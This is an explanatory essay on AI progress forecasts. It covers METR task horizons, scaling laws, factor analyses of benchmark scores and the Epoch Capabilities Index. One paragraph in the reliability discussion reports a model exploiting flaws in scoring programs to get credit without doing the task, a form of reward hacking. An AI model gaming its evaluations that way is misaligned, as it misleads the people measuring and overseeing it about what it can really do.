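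In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel had made a related point: AI companies pay for exercises that teach their systems to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which would be strange if the systems could soon learn such skills on the job. Amodei replied that the exercises are meant to produce general ability, as broad internet text did for GPT-2, and not to cover every skill. That explanation is coherent, but the more a company has to spend on teaching particular programs, the less it can be relying on its systems to learn them as they work.

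### Forecasts for continual learning

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) use the ten-ability definition that Khoja helped write, under which GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close nearly all the remaining gaps, including weaknesses in vision and hearing and the tendency to invent facts. They think continual learning needs a breakthrough, but probably one on the scale of the first reasoning models, smaller than the pre-trained networks behind all current language models.

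Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Memory storage is worth ten points, so even a model that was perfect at everything else would need more than five of them to pass 95%. His forecast therefore implies at least an even chance of substantial progress on continual learning by the end of 2028. The forecast is a personal estimate, and he gives no calculation for it in the article.

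Khoja and Hiscott contradict Amodei less directly than they seem to. Their definition doesn't count a long context window as long-term memory, so in-context learning could never satisfy it. Amodei was forecasting what AI will be able to do, by whatever method. He gave roughly even odds that in one to three years AI would be as good an editor as someone who had worked with Patel for six months, and he was at least 95% confident that this would happen within ten years.

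An employer could test that forecast directly, though few existing evaluations would. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues object that evaluators currently assess a system at release and ignore how it changes with experience. To test Patel's case, a new editor and an AI system could each do the same work for six months with the same feedback, while viewers rated the results each month without knowing which were the AI's. A fresh copy of the AI could then take over with only the notes and files the first had built up. If it did as well from its first day as the first copy did at the end, the written record would have been enough.

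## METR's task horizons and the argument from steady gains

Amodei's optimism about AI editors draws on a broader argument, that AGI will come from doing more of what developers already do:

1. More computation and training data lower a model's prediction error by a predictable amount.
2. Models with lower error can do more kinds of task.
3. Progress so far has not needed a separate invention for each new ability.
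4. So if developers keep going, AI should become as general as people are.

This argument extrapolates from past progress, which could level off before AI reaches human generality. The best-known evidence for it comes from METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's chart shows that the length of the software tasks that models can complete has doubled every few months.

### Computation and cleverness

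Sutton made the historical case in "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own knowledge into programs. This usually helped for a while, but search and learning, general methods that could use ever more computation, eventually did better. Sutton called the lesson bitter because the researchers' own insights had mattered less than they hoped. The essay does not claim that language models will lead to AGI, and Sutton doubts that they are a good example of the lesson, because they depend so heavily on text that people wrote.

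Amodei told Patel that he wrote down a similar idea in 2017, which he called the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, including the amount of computation, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that a model can keep getting better at. He thinks reinforcement learning now improves with scale much as pre-training did. But finding a good objective or better data can take a lot of invention, so the hypothesis is harder to refute than it first appears.

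### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this one:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the average penalty for predicting the next token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is error that no amount of training would remove, because text is partly unpredictable. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. With ten times as many weights and tokens, it gives 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.814.

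Training the larger model takes about 100 times as much computation and halves the part of the error that training can reduce. The typical probability it gives the right token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%. The formula does not predict what else the larger model will be able to do.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities are "emergent", meaning that they appear only in larger models and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller ones. On some arithmetic tasks, accuracy stayed close to zero as models grew and then rose sharply.

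Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sharp rise often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model must get every digit right. If its accuracy on each digit improves steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of sums it gets completely right rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Giving credit for each digit would show smooth improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring methods, both of which can hide gradual progress.

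Some work, such as accounting, still requires every digit to be right. Their argument also explains many of the jumps, but not all of them. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. Lower error tends to bring new abilities, but a scaling law alone isn't enough to predict which ones will come next, or when.

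### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure avoids this problem by tracking what models can do instead of their prediction error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

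The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One is to write code that matches payments made in different currencies and time zones, which takes human experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes, according to Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). To time most of the tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one person took an hour and another took four, the task would count as two hours long. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable timings.

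Each model then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's predicted chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and b is about 0.6. The curve predicts that the model will succeed at 81% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks.

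### The trend from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The first three rows below come from the estimates METR (2026) published in January. The rest come from METR's data file, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reported it in October.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
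| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following random variation in the data too closely. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from 14.5 hours to 12. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

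On November 20, METR released new results on longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the results show that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The doubling time for task horizons depends on which years the trend covers. METR's January figures gave 196 days (about seven months) since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. At that rate, task horizons grow about tenfold per year, compared with a little over threefold at a seven-month doubling time.

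*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning. Its author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning will already take up a large share of computing budgets, so companies won't be able to expand it as quickly. If reinforcement learning did speed up growth, the smooth line on METR's chart combines two sources of progress. Amodei would count reinforcement learning as another thing to scale. Someone else might call it the kind of invention that, according to the argument, progress hasn't needed, and expect the trend to continue only if developers find another.

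### Extrapolating to a month of work

If GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of 40 hours when it came out in September 2026, the horizon would have to double twice to reach a month's work, or 160 hours. That would take about seven months, until April 2027, if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and 14 months, until November 2027, if it doubled every seven months.

The starting point is also uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.5 doublings, or about one year of growth at the faster rate and two at the slower. METR's David Rein wrote of that interval, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

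The calculation also assumes that doubling a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Models could therefore extend their time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This supports Marcus's objection that human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for a machine. But Fithian found that outside that range, multiplying a task's length by the same factor added nearly the same difficulty, so the result casts more doubt on the growth of 2023 and 2024 than on later growth.

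### Reliability

Employers may care more about the 80% horizon, since a model that fails half the time is of limited use to them. For Claude Opus 4.6 this was about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon and only slightly longer than GPT-5.2's 66 minutes, even though the 50% horizon had doubled. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Claude Mythos Preview then reached about four hours at 80%. Reaching a month-long task from there would take more than five doublings, which would last until late 2027 at the faster rate and 2029 at the slower.

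The size of the gap also suggests why models fail. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of work, as in the calculation by Goldfeder and colleagues, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, that would be almost four hours instead of 70 minutes. Some fairly short tasks must therefore be much harder for the model than others. METR saw this in GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Making fewer random mistakes would help GPT-5 with the mixed group, but the tasks it always fails probably require something it can't yet do.

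### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

In METR's January set, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot* points out that with so few tasks in the range that matters, solving one or two more can raise a model's horizon considerably. Many of these tasks were cybersecurity and machine learning problems, which companies deliberately train their models to solve. The November update added longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are also estimates, according to Faisal.

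Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), criticises METR for timing a very small and unrepresentative group of people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all horizons equally doesn't change how fast they grow. It remains untested whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest workers, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and the growth look slower.

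Cheating can matter more than any of this. A model sometimes exploits a flaw in the scoring program to get credit without doing the task. In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. Counting cheating as failure is the natural choice, but it could understate the horizon, because a model that cheats on a task may also have been able to do it honestly.

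### Real work and judgement

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. The 2025 study provides little evidence about AGI, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in response to readers who took the study to mean that AGI would arrive within five years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and general computer use, but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

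Even within AI research, models do much worse on the work that employees actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents completed research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

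Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also argues that real-world progress is much slower than progress on the benchmark.

OpenAI's figures support Naam's view of the size of the gap, but the rate of progress depends on the success rate chosen. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two rows, treated as three-hour and six-hour tasks, gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. These estimates are rough because each curve has only two points, but they suggest that the agents learned to complete many more long tasks while still failing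 often on short ones.

Part of the gap comes from how people's time is measured. METR's testers are new to each task, like freelancers, whereas an employee who knows the project may finish the same work several times faster. A task that METR would call four hours long might count as one hour inside OpenAI. That can't account for all of a 33-fold difference. Real tasks are also less clearly specified and harder to check.

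METR's November update includes some tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in one task, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model of a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so skills like these may improve more slowly than coding. There are too few such tasks to estimate a doubling time for them.

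### How definitions move the forecasts

Published forecasts for AGI differ by more than 20 years, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has one question about "weakly general" AI and another with a more demanding standard. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The AI Futures Project published a scenario called "AI 2027" in April 2025.

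| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, original scenario | An AI does the coding for AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI (July 2026) | One system passes a Turing test, scores 90% on Winograd-style sentences, reaches the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics test, and explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | August 2028 |
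| Metaculus, general AI (July 2026) | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, assembles a model Ferrari from instructions, averages 90% on a wide-ranging knowledge test with at least 75% in every subject, and solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (survey of April and May 2026) | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

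The AI Futures Project has revised its dates since 2025. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute dates are medians.

The exact terms of several of these forecasts matter. For the weaker Metaculus question, the system must have had fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data, which is hard to verify for any model trained on the web. The stronger question depends on robotics, so someone who expected AI to do all office work by 2028 could still answer 2032. The Institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its experts gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the date by which they thought AGI more likely than not would be later than 2050.

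All four forecasts could therefore be right. AI could automate coding in 2027, pass the two Metaculus tests in 2028 and 2032, and surpass professionals in the last office occupation in 2050. But the forecasters disagree about how quickly one milestone would lead to the next. In the AI 2027 scenario, automated coders speed up AI research so much that AI surpasses people at every cognitive task within about a year, whereas the Institute's experts expect slower progress.

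Some early evidence suggests that AI progress has sped up. After an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR concluded that faster growth in training computation was not the cause and that AI's own help accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. If METR is right, simple extrapolation could underestimate the pace of progress on benchmarks, though those gains may not carry over to work that requires judgement.

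## Benchmark correlations and whether AI capability is one property

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number, which makes most sense if capability is one property that models have in different amounts. If so, the argument from steady gains would also be stronger, because increasing that property would improve a model at everything, including tasks nobody had tested. The main evidence is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. People's scores on mental tests follow the same pattern, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about what to conclude from it.

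### Finding a general factor

In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. This pattern, in which all the tests in a set correlate positively, is called the positive manifold. Spearman attributed it to a general factor, g. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.5.

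One way to look for such a factor is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, the spread of scores among the test-takers. Suppose many people take three tests, and each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7. If we rescale each test to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 3. All three tests are related in the same way, so they get equal weights, and the variance of the first component is:

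(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.7) / 3 = 2.4

The 1s are the variances of the separate tests, and the 6 is the three pairs of tests, each counted twice. The first component therefore accounts for 2.4/3, or 80%, of the variance. Two smaller components account for the other 20%, which comes from people doing better on some tests than on others.

If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. That share would be 33% even for three uncorrelated tests, so the percentage means little without the number of tests.

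Factor analysis, the method behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, is similar, but it is meant to separate what the tests share from measurement error and from whatever is specific to each test. Neither method identifies a cause. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that would explain it. The pattern in human scores is very well established, but psychologists still disagree about whether that capacity exists.

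### Factor analyses of AI models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to look for common factors in AI scores. Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample, and Haznitrama and colleagues added newer models in 2026. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and Krakauer's paper both use principal components.

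| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors, with 82% of the variance between them |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | A general factor with about 66%, according to Krakauer, and a smaller one for knowledge and reading |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% |
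| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | Principal components | A first component with about half |
| Krakauer | 19, from a set of 39 | 5, from a set of 14 | Principal components | A first component with 90% |

Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, but concluded that the abilities of language models "are not monolithic". They found three factors, which were comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next token). These factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so someone else could place a general factor above them, as psychologists do with g.

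The study's stronger evidence for separate abilities is that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text. The study is small and covers models from the GPT-3 era. Its three-factor statistical model also fitted the data rather poorly, as the team acknowledged.

Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public website, many of them slight variants of others. They removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing the models' names, which left 591. The results were much the same in two larger samples with less strict filtering. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement (what a model has already learned).

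It is also hard to say what each test measures. In HellaSwag, for example, a model reads a short description, such as one of a dog trying to avoid a bath, and picks the most plausible continuation. Ilić and Gignac classed it as a test of fluid reasoning. Burnell and colleagues classed it as a test of knowledge, but their results grouped it with comprehension.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

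Krakauer also divided the models by release date and analysed each group separately, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding.

| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

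He attributes the rise to companies all following the same recipe of larger models and more text, so that their models differed mainly in how far they had taken it. The factor then weakened as companies began to specialise, for example in reasoning models or coding.

This may be right, but the groups are very small. Krakauer compared the second component with those from 10,000 random reshufflings of the scores, and it was never large enough to rule out chance. The last group was too small to test. The benchmarks also became too easy. When most models score close to 100%, the remaining differences are largely noise, so correlations can fall even if the models haven't become more specialised.

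Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. After he subtracted the factor from the scores on five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If you subtract a student's average mark from each of her marks, the results can't all be above zero. For five tests with equal weights and equal remaining variance, the average correlation has to be −0.25, which is almost exactly what he found.

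Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding. This suggests that some narrower abilities exist besides the general factor, though the grouping is uncertain with only 19 models.

### What else could make scores rise together

Scores on different AI benchmarks could correlate because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age.

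Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, based only on how each benchmark ranked the models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different categories. These correlations may be high partly because some of the benchmarks covered models released years apart. Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, would score above GPT-2 XL, from 2019, on nearly any test.

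Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting the score that each model's release date would predict. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations were still positive, so improvement over time explains only part of the pattern. However, this adjustment doesn't remove differences in size, because companies often release large and small models at about the same time.

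Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the dominant factor in one large set of scores appears to be a proxy for language model size. The dominant factor disappears in an alternative statistical model where size affects several abilities, which in turn affect the scores. After accounting for complexity, this alternative fitted the scores better than ordinary factor analysis did. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws.

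This doesn't prove that there is no general ability. If greater size gives a model a general ability that raises all its scores, removing the effect of size also removes the effect of that ability. But Kearns's results show that we can explain the correlations without a general ability, because greater size could improve several separate abilities at once. If it does, the correlations would still support the argument from steady gains for the abilities that size improves, but they would give less reason to expect improvement in an ability that nobody has tested.

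Models can also resemble one another because they inherit many of the same strengths and weaknesses from a shared base model, as two versions of a Llama model do. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* accounts for this in an analysis of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. It finds three linked abilities, running from general problem solving through instruction following to mathematical reasoning.

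The benchmarks are also similar to one another. Many consist of written questions with easily checked answers, and several test mathematics or coding. Developers know which benchmarks attract attention and try to do well on them. They also train their models on much of the same internet text, so a model that learns more from it will probably improve at history, chemistry and programming together.

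Scores on a less typical test may not correlate with scores on standard benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a picture version of their pattern-completion puzzles. Scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, though with ten models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The average score on all the study's cognitive tests, including these puzzles, correlated at 0.86 with the standard benchmarks.

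### Thomson's alternative to a general ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson challenged Spearman's explanation by showing that overlap between tests could produce a positive manifold without any general ability. For example, people might have 1,000 small abilities that are independent, so that being good at one doesn't make a person more likely to be good at another. Each test uses a random 60% of them, and a person's score is the sum of their levels on those 600.

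Two tests will have about 360 abilities in common, because the second test uses 60% of the 600 in the first. If every ability varies equally between people, the correlation between the tests is the shared part divided by the whole:

360 / 600 = 0.6

Every pair of tests will therefore have a correlation of about 0.6. With 12 tests, the first component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.6)/12, or 63%, of the variance. This is close to the 66% for Ilić and Gignac's 12 AI tests, even though there is no general ability in this example.

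Something similar could be true of language models. A school mathematics problem and a programming task both require a model to follow instructions, keep track of quantities and do arithmetic. Scores on the two tasks would correlate because both use these skills, even if the skills were unrelated to one another.

However, Thomson's model can't fully explain the correlations between AI benchmarks. GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at nearly everything, which would be very unlikely if the small abilities were independent. Something must have improved them together, but it could be the amount and variety of training rather than a single ability inside the model.

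### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. When C and D are equal, the predicted score is 50%. On the original scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. For a benchmark with D = 2 and a = 4, the formula would predict 17% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. With the same a and D = 3, the predictions would be 0.4% and 20%.

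Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their program adjusted the values of C, D and a until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They could then compare an old model tested only on easy benchmarks with a new one tested only on hard ones, if scores from enough other models link the two sets of benchmarks.

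The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a large collection of Winograd-style sentences, while the published index uses a different scale on which GPT-5 scores about 150. They wrote that they chose a single number for simplicity and that it does not really capture a model's capabilities. Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

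Epoch AI found the same tendency when it applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component gave positive weight to every benchmark. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weight to tasks such as operating a computer and negative weight to video understanding and very hard mathematics problems. The five models that ranked highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

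The first component may look stronger than it is, because many scores were missing and Epoch AI estimated them from the scores of similar models. This method assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks will have similar scores on others, which is part of what the analysis is meant to test.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but customers want all of them, so companies improve them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

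Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. The money that companies spend on specialised training exercises is better evidence, though not conclusive, because Amodei expects such exercises to produce general ability as well.

The deep explanation would be more plausible if the general factor also predicted models' scores on a benchmark unlike anything in their training data. But outsiders rarely know what is in that data, so they can't easily tell which benchmarks are unlike it.

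### Adding people to the scale

The formula behind the index always predicts a higher score for the test-taker with the higher capability, so it can't describe a person who beats a model on one benchmark and loses to it on another. This happens often. Most people do very well on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but score close to chance on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and many models show the opposite pattern.

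In 2026 researchers extended the index to include several groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and replaced the single scale with four:

- **Fluid intelligence**, based mainly on abstract puzzles. The leading models were probably above the average person but below experts.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning.** The leading models were above every human group. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored about 95%, experts 81% and skilled non-specialists 22%, which is slightly worse than guessing.
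- **Agentic capabilities**, meaning long tasks such as software projects. The leading models were about level with skilled non-specialists.
- **Older question-answering tests.** Nobody had given most of these to recent models, so they say little about how people compare with current AI.

The four scales were much better than one scale at predicting scores the researchers had withheld, but the results are still uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the calculation gave inconsistent answers until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as non-specialists at every skill. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently and put the leading models below the average person on fluid intelligence.

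Haznitrama and colleagues also found that, in their own tests, the versions that were hard for people were not the ones that were hard for eight of the ten models, and sometimes the order was reversed. The difficulty patterns of the other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, resembled a typical person's about as closely as people's patterns resembled one another. A general factor among AI models therefore need not be the same as the general factor among people.

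### Whether capability has a natural unit

Even if models could be ranked on one scale, we might not be able to say how much more capable one is than another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the problem with measuring temperature. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as one from 20°C to 30°C, but nobody has established that equal steps on an AI index are equal increases in capability.

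In the Epoch Capabilities Index, the sizes of the gaps between models depend on the curve in the formula. Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. We could replace each number C with e^C, which gives 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and change the curve to compensate. The predicted scores and the order of the models would be the same, but the second gap would be much larger than the first. We can't determine from the benchmark scores alone which version is right.

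The choice of measure can therefore affect whether progress seems steady or accelerating. The index has risen in roughly a straight line, while time horizons have grown exponentially. If every added minute of time horizon counted as an equal gain in capability, the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it, which is hard to believe.

Changes in the benchmarks could also be mistaken for changes in the models. The index rose faster after mid-2024, when reasoning models appeared. Many new benchmarks from that period test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and their scores respond more sharply to differences between models. The essay suggests that this may have exaggerated the acceleration, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic may have the same problem, because it assumes a point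 on the index represents the same improvement at different times.

Capability could still be one property even though it has no natural unit. People could tell that one thing was hotter than another long before physicists had a theory of temperature. The index is still useful, because a consistent scale can show which models are ahead. But the lack of a natural unit is a reason to distrust claims that one model is twice as capable as another, and to be cautious about claims that progress has doubled in speed.

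### What one score can predict

The index is good at predicting some results that were not used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues took the models with time horizons published by METR, fitted a relationship between the index and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. The comparison covers models of very different ability, so the index would probably be less useful for choosing between two leading models released in the same month.

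Successful prediction doesn't require a general ability. In Thomson's example, a person's total on all 1,000 abilities would correlate at about 0.77 with their score on any one test. The total would be a good guide to a new test that used the same abilities, but it wouldn't predict scores on one that used different abilities. This possibility is hard to exclude because, as Federiakin (2025) explains in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, people use intelligence in an unlimited number of situations, so nobody can prove that a set of questions, however large, covers all of it.

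A general factor also can't show how capable models are, because it describes only the differences between them. If every model lost 20 points on every test, the correlations would stay the same. Ilić and Gignac discuss a proposal by Gignac and Szodorai to use "artificial general intelligence" for the pattern of correlations, whatever the models' level of ability. A group of weak models could have AGI by that definition.

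Factor analysis also misses any ability that all the models lack. If every model in a study scored zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the scores would not vary, so they could not correlate with other scores or affect the general factor.

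## A claimed proof that human-like intelligence cannot feasibly be learned from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have a mathematical proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". According to them, any AI that engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. A proof could show that AI will never gain some ability, which no benchmark can do because the next model might have that ability.

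They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation, so a computer could in principle think like a person. But they deny that anyone could find the right program in a realistic amount of time.

### What makes a problem intractable

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, n. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, a method that needs n³ steps takes about half a millisecond when n is 80. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes a millisecond when n is 20, 37 years when n is 60 and 38 million years when n is 80. With the second method, a computer a thousand times faster could only handle an n about ten larger in the same time.

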